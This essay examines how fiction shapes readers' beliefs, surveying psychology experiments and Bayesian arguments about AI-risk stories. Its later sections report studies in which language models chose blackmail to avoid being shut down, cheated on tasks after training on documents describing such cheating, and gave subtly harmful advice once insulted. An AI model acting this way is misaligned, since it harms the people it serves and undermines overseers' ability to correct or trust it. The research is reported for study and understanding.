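Priest's contradiction is easy to spot because the story is about it. The trouble with Haldeman's "exactly zero" is much easier to miss, and a reader who had never heard of Einstein's train would have no reason to question it. "Runaround" is also vague about the part that might be impossible. Asimov tells us a lot about how Donovan worded his order, but almost nothing about how a "positronic brain" recognises that a human is in danger. We can easily picture how a robot that never lets anyone come to harm would behave, but that doesn't tell us whether anyone could build it.

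## What do readers come to believe from fiction?

"Runaround" gives readers no reason to think anyone could build a robot that never lets a person come to harm, but some may finish the story believing it anyway. For more than thirty years, psychologists have given people stories and then tested what they believe.

### Who invented the light bulb?

The simplest of these experiments test general knowledge. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories that made claims about the real world, some of them false, and then take a test after a short delay. People were more likely to give an answer if they had read it in a story, whether it was right or wrong. Reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect.

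The readers knew they were using the stories to answer the questions. But reading the stories also made them more likely to think they had known the answers before the experiment, even when the answers were errors that people who hadn't read them rarely gave. A reader who thinks she already knew something has no reason to ask whether the novel was a good source for it.

Stories can mislead even readers who knew the right answers. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) tested people's knowledge two weeks before they read stories containing errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". Some people who had first answered correctly later gave the story's answer, even on questions where they had been most confident. The stories affected people's answers as much when they had known the fact as when they hadn't.

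Warning readers about errors in fiction doesn't seem to help much. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) warned students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on the stories just as much. Simpler prose, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes, made no difference either. The students did better when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error, but according to Dreyer (2013), they still repeated about 5 per cent of the errors they had caught.

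Films can have the same effect. Marsh and Yang (2017), in *Believing Things That Are Not True*, describe experiments in which people read an accurate passage describing Mozart as a polite and respectful child. Many presumably remembered this, but a clip from *Amadeus* showing him as childish and eccentric still influenced their later answers.

Readers may come to believe claims from fiction partly because they remember a claim and forget where they got it. Forgetting the source can't fully explain the results, since the readers in the first experiment knew they were using the stories. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) also argues that keeping track of sources is not enough to explain the results, and notes that psychologists have no unified theory of how people process fiction differently from fact.

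A quiz answer doesn't always reflect a belief, since someone who writes "Franklin" may just be writing the first name that comes to mind. The psychologists also planted the errors themselves, so their results show how easily people pick up a falsehood but not how many falsehoods an ordinary novel contains. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, say it is still unresolved whether the beliefs people get from fiction are more often right than wrong.

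### A murder at the mall

Most people who worry about fiction's influence are thinking of broader beliefs than who invented what. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) studied these broader beliefs and **transportation**, a reader's absorption in a story. To measure transportation, they asked readers to rate fifteen statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", on a seven-point scale.

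In their first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Some saw it laid out as a newspaper report and others as a short story in a fiction magazine. The label didn't affect how absorbed they were or, overall, what they believed afterwards. About a third of the students got the label wrong or couldn't remember it. Among the 63 who remembered correctly, those with the fiction label thought stabbings were more common than those with the newspaper label did.

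The more absorbed half of the students also thought stabbings were more common. They scored 11.35 on an index of perceived frequency, against 10.26 for the less absorbed half, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. They were also more in favor of restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, but that difference was small enough that it could have been chance.

Students who already thought the world was violent may have found the story more gripping, since absorption was not randomly assigned. To check this, Green and Brock asked another 50 students for their views several weeks beforehand, and these views did not predict how absorbed the students became. In a later experiment with 258 people, they told some to look for words that a fourth-grader might not understand, which reduced both absorption and agreement with the story. This is better evidence that absorption matters, but people looking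 for hard words probably also take in less of the plot.

"Murder at the Mall" was a true story, adapted from a doctor's book about how people die. But one murder is almost no evidence of how often murders happen, so the students had no good reason to raise their estimates even if they believed the newspaper label. In the combined results of the first three experiments, absorbed readers also agreed more that good people often suffer and that crime doesn't pay, although the first belief suggests an unjust world and the second a just one. Green and Brock had expected this, because the girl was innocent and the killer gained nothing, but it shows that a reader can draw conclusions from a story that fit poorly with each other.

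They also asked 69 readers to circle anything in the story that seemed false, and the more absorbed readers circled less. Absorption may make people less critical, or people who notice fewer faults may become absorbed more easily.

David Lewis suggested that readers learn from a story by checking it against their own experience. Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* later tested a similar idea by having 152 students read about a gay man attending his college fraternity's reunion. Readers with relevant experience, such as having gay friends, were more absorbed. But absorbed readers agreed more with the story whether or not they had such experience, so agreement didn't depend on having anything to check the story against.

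### How large is the effect, and does it last?

Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found that a story's influence on beliefs can grow over time in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase over Time* (2007). They gave 81 people either a story containing true and false claims about the real world or a control story without them. The false claims had a large effect on beliefs straight away and a larger one among people who answered two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but after two weeks their certainty was back to normal.

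Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. Marsh and Yang trace the idea to the Second World War, when a propaganda film changed American soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that people forget the source faster than the message. Readers of a novel would then forget that a claim came from fiction before they forgot the claim itself. But 81 people is a small sample, and one experiment isn't enough to establish how often the effect occurs.

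Analyses that pool many experiments find that stories persuade people, though not by much. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis found correlations of 0.17 between exposure to a narrative and beliefs that agreed with it, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though only five studies measured behaviour. A correlation of 0.17 means that exposure accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in people's beliefs. The results were mixed on whether fictional and factual narratives differed in their effects.

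An average like this hides a lot of inconsistency. Currie, in *Papers on learning from fiction*, lists experiments that he and Aino Petterson ran with others on stories about a monkey's plight:

| Readers | Text they compared with the fiction | Result of reading the fiction |
|---|---|---|
| 363 | True story or factual text about a monkey | No significant increase in concern or willingness to donate |
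| 121 | True story unrelated to animals | More concern and more willingness to donate |
| 184 | True story unrelated to animals, with worse abuse in the fiction | No benefit on either measure |
| 290 | True story, about a monkey or a lizard | More concern, but no more willingness to donate |

The researchers concluded that the effect on concern for animals was limited. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results.

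Sometimes a story might justify the change in belief it causes. Calvert Jones and Celia Paris's *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction such as *The Hunger Games* made people more willing to say that radical political action, especially violence, can be justified. In the first experiment the difference was about eight percentage points. Someone who had thought that violent rebellion is always wrong could reasonably treat *The Hunger Games* as a counterexample, as Carroll did with *The Third Man*. But she would need other reasons to think that her own government resembled the one in the book.

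The quality of an argument seems to matter less when it is part of a story. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, review a meta-analysis in which narratives met less resistance than other messages, even when the intent to persuade was obvious. They also cite work by Rebecca Krause and Derek Rucker, who found that people think less about arguments when they read them in a story. A story may therefore help someone with weak arguments, while someone with strong arguments may do better to state the facts. A favourable review can also make people more absorbed in a story without changing what the story claims.

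### Is it the vividness?

Stories are concrete, easy to picture and emotionally interesting, but this vividness may not explain these effects. In a 1982 review called "Stalking the Elusive 'Vividness' Effect", Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reported that most experiments comparing a vivid version of some information with a dull one found no difference in how well it persuaded people. The main exception was that an individual case history often persuaded people more than statistics did. But a case history differs from a table of statistics in several ways, so its vividness may not be the reason.

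Part of the problem may be that experimenters made the wrong things vivid. Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues reported in 2011 that vivid language helped when it described the central point of a message, but could distract people from that point when it described something else. Readers of a story about AI might therefore remember a gruesome detail well but have little idea what was supposed to follow from it.

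Later work also complicates the exception for case histories. In a 2015 meta-analysis of health messages, Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistical evidence had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narrative evidence had more influence on what people intended to do.

However, pictures can affect belief without adding evidence. Marsh and Yang describe an experiment in which people were more likely to accept that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches when they saw a photograph of macadamia nuts beside the claim, though the photograph gave no information about peaches. An unrelated picture did not have this effect. The photograph may have made the claim easier to think about, which people tend to take as a sign of truth. De Smedt and De Cruz suggest comparing bare and detailed versions of a story, but the comparison would need to allow for this tendency,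 since the detailed version could seem truer merely because readers find it easier to picture.

### Can a story make us better at reading minds?

A story might improve a skill even if the beliefs people take from it are unreliable. The best-known claim of this kind comes from David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano, who reported five experiments in *Science* in 2013. People who had just read a few pages of literary fiction did better on tests of understanding others' mental states than people who had read non-fiction, popular fiction or nothing. The popular fiction included "Space Jockey", a science fiction story by Heinlein.

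One of their main tests was Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people see photographs of actors' eyes and choose the word that best describes what each actor is thinking or feeling. Wimmer and colleagues classify it as a test of recognising emotions, a narrower skill than understanding minds in general.

In 2016, Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues tried to repeat the result with 792 people and found no advantage for literary fiction. Wimmer and colleagues cite several more failed replications and null results.

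They also pooled 70 experiments in which more than 11,000 people either read fiction or did something else. Fiction readers scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, which means a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 54 per cent of the time. The advantage was 0.23 over people who read nothing and 0.10 over people who read non-fiction, so a good part of it may come from reading in general rather than from fiction.

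The benefit was statistically significant for empathy and for working out what others are thinking, but not for knowledge, which the experiments tested with questions on subjects such as dinosaurs and autism. The differences between these outcomes were not significant either, so this doesn't prove that fiction is worse at teaching facts than at improving empathy. Since most people in these experiments read only one short text, the small gain may reflect a temporary focus on other people rather than a lasting skill.

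Wimmer and colleagues also combined 114 studies of how much fiction people had read over their lives. People who had read more did somewhat better on cognitive tests, with a correlation of 0.16, and the link was strongest for verbal ability. But people who are good with words probably read more fiction in the first place, so we can't tell how much of the difference the fiction caused.

### Killer robots and a nerve agent

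Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of drawing on fears from science fiction. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the study on the website Good Authority. They used the phrase "killer robots" in only some versions of the survey. They also asked half the sample about the weapons first and then about which science fiction films and series they had seen, and reversed the order for the other half.

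Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on opinion overall. In an earlier survey, Carpenter likewise found that support for the ban campaign was the same whether or not she used its name, which includes the phrase. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the questions about films first.

Young and Carpenter suggest that most Americans oppose autonomous weapons for reasons that have little to do with films. They may be right, but nobody in their experiment watched a film, so it tested only the effect of reminding people of films they already knew. Almost every American adult has come across the Terminator, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. People who already distrust military machines may also choose to watch more films about them, although this wouldn't explain why the order of the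 questions affected the keenest viewers' answers.

Tabi Ward and colleagues wrote short accounts of AI harms: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each account had two versions. One was a story about an individual victim, and the other described the scale of the problem with statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one version and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

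Readers' concern rose after every story, and rose more when the story had an individual victim. Readers found those versions more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness accounted for the difference. The analysis can't prove this, because a story about one victim also differs from a set of statistics in other ways, as Taylor and Thompson had pointed out about case histories.

The most compelling version was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only one set in an invented future, since the researchers had based the others on news reports. Reading about a real deepfake gave someone who had never heard of deepfakes a good reason to be more concerned, but the nerve agent attack had not happened. A nerve agent is also much more frightening than a biased camera, so this may not mean that people prefer fiction to fact. But people's concern didn't depend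 on whether the event had occurred.

### What readers reject

Green and Appel report that people are more likely to adopt a story's general claims than details specific to its world. Viewers of a political drama may adopt the views about politics it presents, but they don't think its fictional president is in office. Similarly, a reader of *R.U.R.* is unlikely to believe that Domin's island exists, and more likely to form a belief about what artificial workers would do.

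A story can influence readers' beliefs even when they are told that its case is unusual. Jeffrey Strange and Cynthia Leung gave people a story about a student who drops out of high school. They told some readers that the case was not typical, but the story still influenced what those readers thought about why students drop out.

People also reject errors more often when they are blatant. Marsh and Yang mention that when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people don't notice that it should be Noah, even though they know the story. Moses is similar enough to Noah that the error is easy to miss. So readers filter what they read largely by whether it sounds right to them.

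In these experiments, people's beliefs generally moved towards the story whether it was right or wrong, so how much truth they learn depends mostly on the author's accuracy. Suppose a novel makes a hundred claims about the real world, ninety of them true, and readers accept one in five regardless of truth. On average they gain eighteen true beliefs and two false ones, and can't tell which are which. This is a fairly good result, and readers of *The Martian* may do even better because Weir looked up so much of his science. If only thirty of the claims were true, readers would gain six true beliefs and fourteen false ones.

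Nobody knows the proportion for claims about superhuman machines, and readers who got their idea of such machines from other stories cannot judge those claims well by whether they sound right.

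## When does an imagined AI future count as evidence?

Someone who judges a fictional machine by its resemblance to other fictional machines is treating invented events as observed ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, calls this mistake generalising from fictional evidence. He complained in 2007 that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people began by asking whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

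When Yudkowsky asked people to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they would object that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though citing a war from history. They didn't think the films were prophecies. The *Terminator* films give 29 August 1997 as the date of a nuclear war started by machines, and their fans did not take shelter that day.

Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had said that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to think that connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent. Their example was Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, who doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Blumenthal was fictional and had never had any.

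### What a plot leaves out

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that stories don't contain probability distributions, which list the possible outcomes with the likelihood of each. He parodies a story that includes one: the hero boards an alien spacecraft, and there is a 30 per cent chance that he is carrying a titanium sword, a 20 per cent chance that it is a crowbar, and a 45 per cent chance that it is a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge. Nobody could write a whole novel this way, because the author has to decide what happens even when the characters don't know. Mark Twain ended one story by admitting that he couldn't see how to get his hero out of trouble, but he didn't give probabilities for the possible ways out.

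A forecaster can state a 60 per cent chance that a machine will obey its makers, but a novelist who believes the same has to write about either an obedient machine or a disobedient one, and will probably choose whichever makes the better plot. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when we last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it. He thought such a film wouldn't be much fun to watch, but that its scenario might be much more probable than human heroes fighting off an army of robots.

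The physicist and novelist John Cramer listed several other pressures on writers in 1990, and the economist Robin Hanson later quoted him in a post about the biases of science fiction. Overly powerful technology spoils the suspense. Readers get lost if the future is too unlike the present. A novel has to follow a few characters, although real technological revolutions involve thousands of important people. The characters also can't be much more intelligent than their author, which is a problem in a story about superhuman machines.

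These pressures distort stories about AI in different directions. Fictional machines may rebel more often than real ones would, because a plot needs conflict. They may also be easier to fight, because the conflict has to last the whole story. So a reader can't correct for drama just by worrying less about AI.

### What we learn from the existence of a film

Bayes' rule says how much an observation should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. Its simplest form uses odds, so a probability of 10 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 9. If H is the hypothesis and E is the observation, then

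P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The left side is the odds of the hypothesis after the observation, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the **likelihood ratio**, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced machines will turn on their makers, and then sees a film in which they do. She has observed only that a studio released a film about a rebellion. If the studio was 90 per cent likely to make the film whether or not real machines will rebel, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and her odds stay at 1 to 9 even if the film frightens her.

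Perhaps screenwriters pick up a little of what worries engineers. If a film about a machine rebellion had a 95 per cent chance of appearing in a world where machines will rebel and a 90 per cent chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, and a viewer who put the chance of rebellion at 10 per cent should raise her estimate to about 10.5 per cent. A hundred independent films like this would raise it to about 96 per cent. But screenwriters watch each other's films, so the hundredth may add almost no evidence about engineers' worries beyond what the first provided.

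Her hypothesis was also quite general. Someone who asks whether AI systems will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has chosen one very specific future out of an enormous number. Yudkowsky compares this to a hypothesis that needs 100 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. If the odds start at about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, then 98 bits bring them to about 1 to 4, and ten more bring them to 256 to 1. His figure is only an illustration, but it shows that most of the evidence is needed just to make the capsules worth discussing, and people who start from the film discuss them without that evidence.

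### Many steps and many routes

A plot also becomes less probable as it gets longer. Two events together are never more probable than either one alone (the **conjunction rule**). We find the probability of a whole plot by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose a novel's plot has five steps: a company builds a system that is better than people at AI research, the system has aims that its makers didn't intend, their tests don't reveal those aims, the system gets hold of money and computers outside the company, and nobody manages to shut it down. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the whole plot has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A reader who found every step quite likely might finish the book thinking that the whole story was too. If the author adds a detail with a one in ten chance,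 such as the city where it all happens, the probability falls to about 3 per cent. Yet Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that extra detail can make a story seem more probable.

Readers can also underestimate a plot's probability if they judge each step separately before multiplying, because the same cause could make all the steps likely. For example, a company racing its rivals might skimp on testing, security and emergency planning. If the first of five steps has an 80 per cent chance, and each later one has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the plot's probability is about 65 per cent.

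There can be a substantial chance of disaster even if each story about how it might happen is far-fetched, so people who dismiss AI risk because one story is far-fetched may be underestimating it. Suppose there are twenty independent routes to a disaster, each with a 2 per cent chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. A critic who proves that one route is impossible reduces the total only to about 32 per cent. *Fail Safe* got its route to nuclear war wrong, but we can't infer from that error how many other routes there were.

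The calculation depends heavily on the routes being independent. The total is 2 per cent if all twenty need the same rare condition and always happen together, and 40 per cent if no two can both happen. The calculation also requires a reason to think that there are twenty routes and that each has a 2 per cent chance. A novelist can easily invent twenty, but if each has a chance of one in a thousand, the total is about 2 per cent. The same reasoning applies to hopeful stories. A detailed novel about an AI system that cures every disease is very unlikely to come true as written, but there may be many other ways for things to go well.

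### How a story can change a careful reader's mind

A story can be evidence if its author knows something and the plot reflects it. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a community around "hard" science fiction whose members try to make projections that fit our best understanding of the world. Their stories are probably better evidence than a studio's. We can test whether a story is evidence by asking what its author would have written if she had believed the opposite. If she would have written much the same story, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the story is weak evidence, however much she knows.

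Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist, so his views on enhanced minds deserve some weight. Yudkowsky thinks we can say that Vinge chose to make Blumenthal weak, for reasons that may or may not include his best forecast. An obvious reason unrelated to forecasting is that, if Blumenthal had kept all his hardware, Vinge would have had to write convincing dialogue for someone far more intelligent than himself. He might therefore have damaged the hardware whatever he believed about brain-computer interfaces, so we learn very little from his choice.

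A story can also counter a claim that something is impossible by describing a way it could happen. Suppose someone says that a program without a body could never stop its owners from switching it off. We can then imagine a program that handles a company's email. It learns from the messages that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it threatens to expose him. A person with an email account could do each of these things, so "never" was too strong. But the story gives no reason to think that a real program would do this, so we can't infer from it how far above zero the probability is.

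In this case researchers have turned the story into an experiment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI models from across the industry sometimes chose blackmail when researchers put them in invented situations like this one. The researchers made up the engineer and his affair, but the models chose what to do. Brunetière had told Zola that to experiment on Coupeau he would need a real Coupeau, and these researchers had real models. The models' choices are evidence about them in a way that the email story alone is not. They are weaker evidence about what the models would do in a real company, because the test may resemble fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude, Anthropic's model, took it for the beginning of a dramatic story.

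A story can show readers what their own beliefs imply without giving them new evidence. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that companies will soon let AI systems run whole businesses without supervision. He also thinks that, if they do, there is a 40 per cent chance that one of these systems will cause a financial crash. Together, these beliefs imply at least a 20 per cent chance of such a crash, but he might have said 5 per cent if asked directly. A novel about such a business could make him notice the inconsistency. He would then have a good reason to change his mind, even if the novel's likelihood ratio is exactly 1. He could do so by raising the last estimate or by lowering one of the first two.

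Stating these beliefs outside the story helps, because readers may otherwise combine the wrong ones. Yudkowsky uses stories himself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares tell a parable about alchemists who keep trying to turn lead into gold, although the king will execute anyone who fails, along with their whole village. One critic thought the gold stood for a godlike AI, which the critic considered impossible to build, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for making such an AI share human aims.

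Finally, a story may suggest a hypothesis that nobody had considered. Bayes' rule can't do this, because a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys an alien civilisation while believing he is playing a training game. A reader who had imagined only loyal machines and hostile ones might now consider a machine that does terrible harm because it thinks nothing is real. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly suggests that AI systems could conclude they are in a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players. His essay is quoted in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critique of the company.

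The novel gives us no reason to think this likely, but once we have the hypothesis we can look for evidence. According to a comment on the same critique, some of Google's Gemini models have rejected the current date and treated questions about the real world as part of a simulation. That is at least a small reason to take the idea seriously.

Reading many stories may help more than reading one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that people who have never read science fiction tend to imagine the future as the present with jetpacks, because that is the only future they know. But a hundred novels chosen for drama may all leave out the same dull possibilities, such as a machine that slowly makes a company's accounts impossible to understand.

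### When the machines read the stories

The calculations so far assume that a story has no effect on whether its events come true. This is true of a novel about an asteroid, which can't bring one closer. But a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money until it does fail, even if the person who started the rumour knew nothing about the bank. Stories about AI might have a similar effect, because developers train AI models on internet text that includes science fiction.

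OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls this possibility **self-fulfilling misalignment**. An AI system is misaligned if it acts on aims its developers did not want, and the worry is that models trained on depictions of misaligned AI will learn to behave the same way. If so, even a film made purely for drama could make a machine rebellion slightly more likely. The film's likelihood ratio would then be above 1, although the filmmakers had no special knowledge.

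In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained one copy of Claude on fake documents saying Claude often cheats on its tasks, and another on documents saying it never does. The first copy cheated more. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that this tendency dropped sharply after ordinary post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. The group has an interest in the question because it wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes badly wrong.

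Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. These are the percentages of bad choices before post-training:

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
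| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI that a model is trained on clearly affects its behaviour here, but the documents about misaligned AI had a fairly small effect, and none in situations they didn't cover. After post-training, the model trained on them made bad choices 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But when the researchers added such documents only late in the main training, the figure was 45 per cent, even after post-training.

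Most of this concerns documents in general, and fiction did less well. Tice and colleagues added out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The novels reduced bad choices much less than documents written for the purpose did, possibly because most of a novel is scenery and plot. The purpose-written documents also closely resembled the test.

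Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction. They think Claude probably learned from science fiction to expect bad behaviour from an AI, and fell back on that expectation when its safety training didn't cover a situation. They trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AI systems, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. They are unsure what the stories need to contain for this to work.

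*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* objects that this result doesn't show what caused the blackmail. ("Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about.) Claude might have been imitating the many human blackmailers it had read about, or later training might have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, many good examples could have covered up the problem. One reply is that the result at least shows that what a model reads early on still affects it after later training. Both points seem right. Similarly, a lack of aspirin doesn't cause headaches, but we can still learn something about how headaches work from the fact that aspirin cures them.

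A later experiment makes the idea about human blackmailers more plausible. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training a model on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice, none of which included machines. In 100 of them, a helpful character is insulted and begins to give subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave subtly harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. Models also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled them, so a helpful clerk who turns on his employer might influence a model more than a murderous robot would.

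A few examples in later training can outweigh what a model has read. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, gave a model many documents about an invented charter for choosing trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour profit, that figure fell to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked about it.

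A novelist who worries that their stories could influence AI models probably has little to fear from writing one more book. AI Futures Project calls its own writing a drop in the ocean, and adds that developers can leave such stories out of the training text if they turn out to be harmful. Models have already been trained on thousands of stories about rebellious machines, so our estimate of the risk should include any effect of those stories before we hear about the next one.

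## Does working through a story improve people's forecasts?

A novel about an AI-run business could make a reader's estimates more consistent by showing him what his beliefs imply. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied how imagining a future affects people's estimates, and in many of the experiments the estimates became less consistent.

### A Russian invasion of Poland

In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, by the conjunction rule, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

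The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. But when Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, 57 per cent of another group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they left out the description of Linda, hardly anyone made the mistake. People seem to have judged how well each statement fitted her character rather than how probable it was.

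In July 1982 they ran a similar test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the break alone, and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses.)

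Each forecaster saw only one version, so, as *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody could have taken the break alone to mean a break without an invasion. But the invasion gave the second group a route to a break that the first group may not have thought of, so the mistake could be in the first group's lower estimate. The two averages violate the conjunction rule, so at least one group was wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. Neither event happened in 1983, which was the likely outcome under either estimate.

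Tversky and Kahneman think people are drawn towards the easier question of how likely a break would be if Russia did invade. Suppose a forecaster thinks an invasion has a 1 per cent chance and would lead to a break 30 per cent of the time. The chance of both is 0.3 per cent, but the 30 per cent figure comes to mind and pulls the final answer up.

This explanation fits another of their results. They described a businessman who had a conviction for smuggling and was under police investigation, and asked students to rank what the police might conclude. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent of students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When that possibility included a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 per cent did. Adding a motive can only lower the probability that the whole description is true. Novelists often supply motives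 because readers find unexplained actions hard to believe.

### Imagining President Carter

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had people imagine an outcome themselves, whereas the forecasters in Istanbul only read an extra clause. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Earlier experiments had found a similar effect when people explained how an event might happen, and psychologists had attributed it to the causes those people thought of. Carroll suggested a simpler reason, that people judge an event more likely when it is easier to imagine.

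Kahneman and Tversky described a related habit in 1982, the **simulation heuristic**, in which people judge whether something will happen by how easily they can imagine a scene that leads to it. People use much the same ability to picture Gendler's four elephants in a living room. But practice makes a scene easier to imagine without making the event any more likely.

The effect extends to people's own lives. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982 that people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them.

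Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people imagine or explain an outcome by temporarily assuming it is true and seeing how well it accounts for what they know. Meanwhile, they interpret the problem in terms of that outcome, look for information that bears on it, and neglect the alternatives. This makes them more confident in the outcome, and some of that added confidence remains when they stop. On his account, any task that makes people treat a claim as true will produce the effect. Later research supports the effect at least for explanation. Tešić and Hahn write that studies have consistently found that explaining an event raises confidence in it.

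If Koehler is right, novels probably have a similar effect, because reading one involves treating invented events as true for several hours. A higher estimate can be justified, since imagining a Carter victory could remind a student of good reasons to expect one. But the forecasts of Carroll's students differed according to which candidate he had told them to imagine winning, and his instruction had no bearing on how Americans would vote.

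### Canada falls apart, several times

Scenario consultants would answer that the trouble comes from imagining only one future, and that their clients imagine several. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this claim on political experts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which is mostly about how well experts predict. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one big idea, and "foxes", who are more self-critical and draw on many ideas. The foxes usually predicted better.

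In scenario exercises, Tetlock had experts imagine ways Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. In one scenario, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. Before the exercises, according to Bryan Caplan's *Mind Wide Open*, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent, though only one of the outcomes could happen.

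In a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that working through scenarios inflated the estimates of experts on the subject more than those of well-informed amateurs, and those of foxes more than those of hedgehogs. Presumably, people who know a lot about Canada can more easily think of convincing ways for it to break up. Scenarios of change inflated estimates more than scenarios in which things stayed the same, and more detail made the effect worse.

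Scaling the experts' numbers down until they add up to 100 works only if every estimate has grown in the same proportion. Suppose an expert gives Canada an 80 per cent chance of staying together and a 20 per cent chance of breaking up. She then imagines four kinds of break-up and gives them 25, 20, 18 and 15 per cent, without changing her 80. The total is now 158. If she scales everything down to total 100, Canada has a 51 per cent chance of staying together and a 49 per cent chance of breaking up. Her estimate of a break-up has more than doubled, although she has learned nothing new about Canada.

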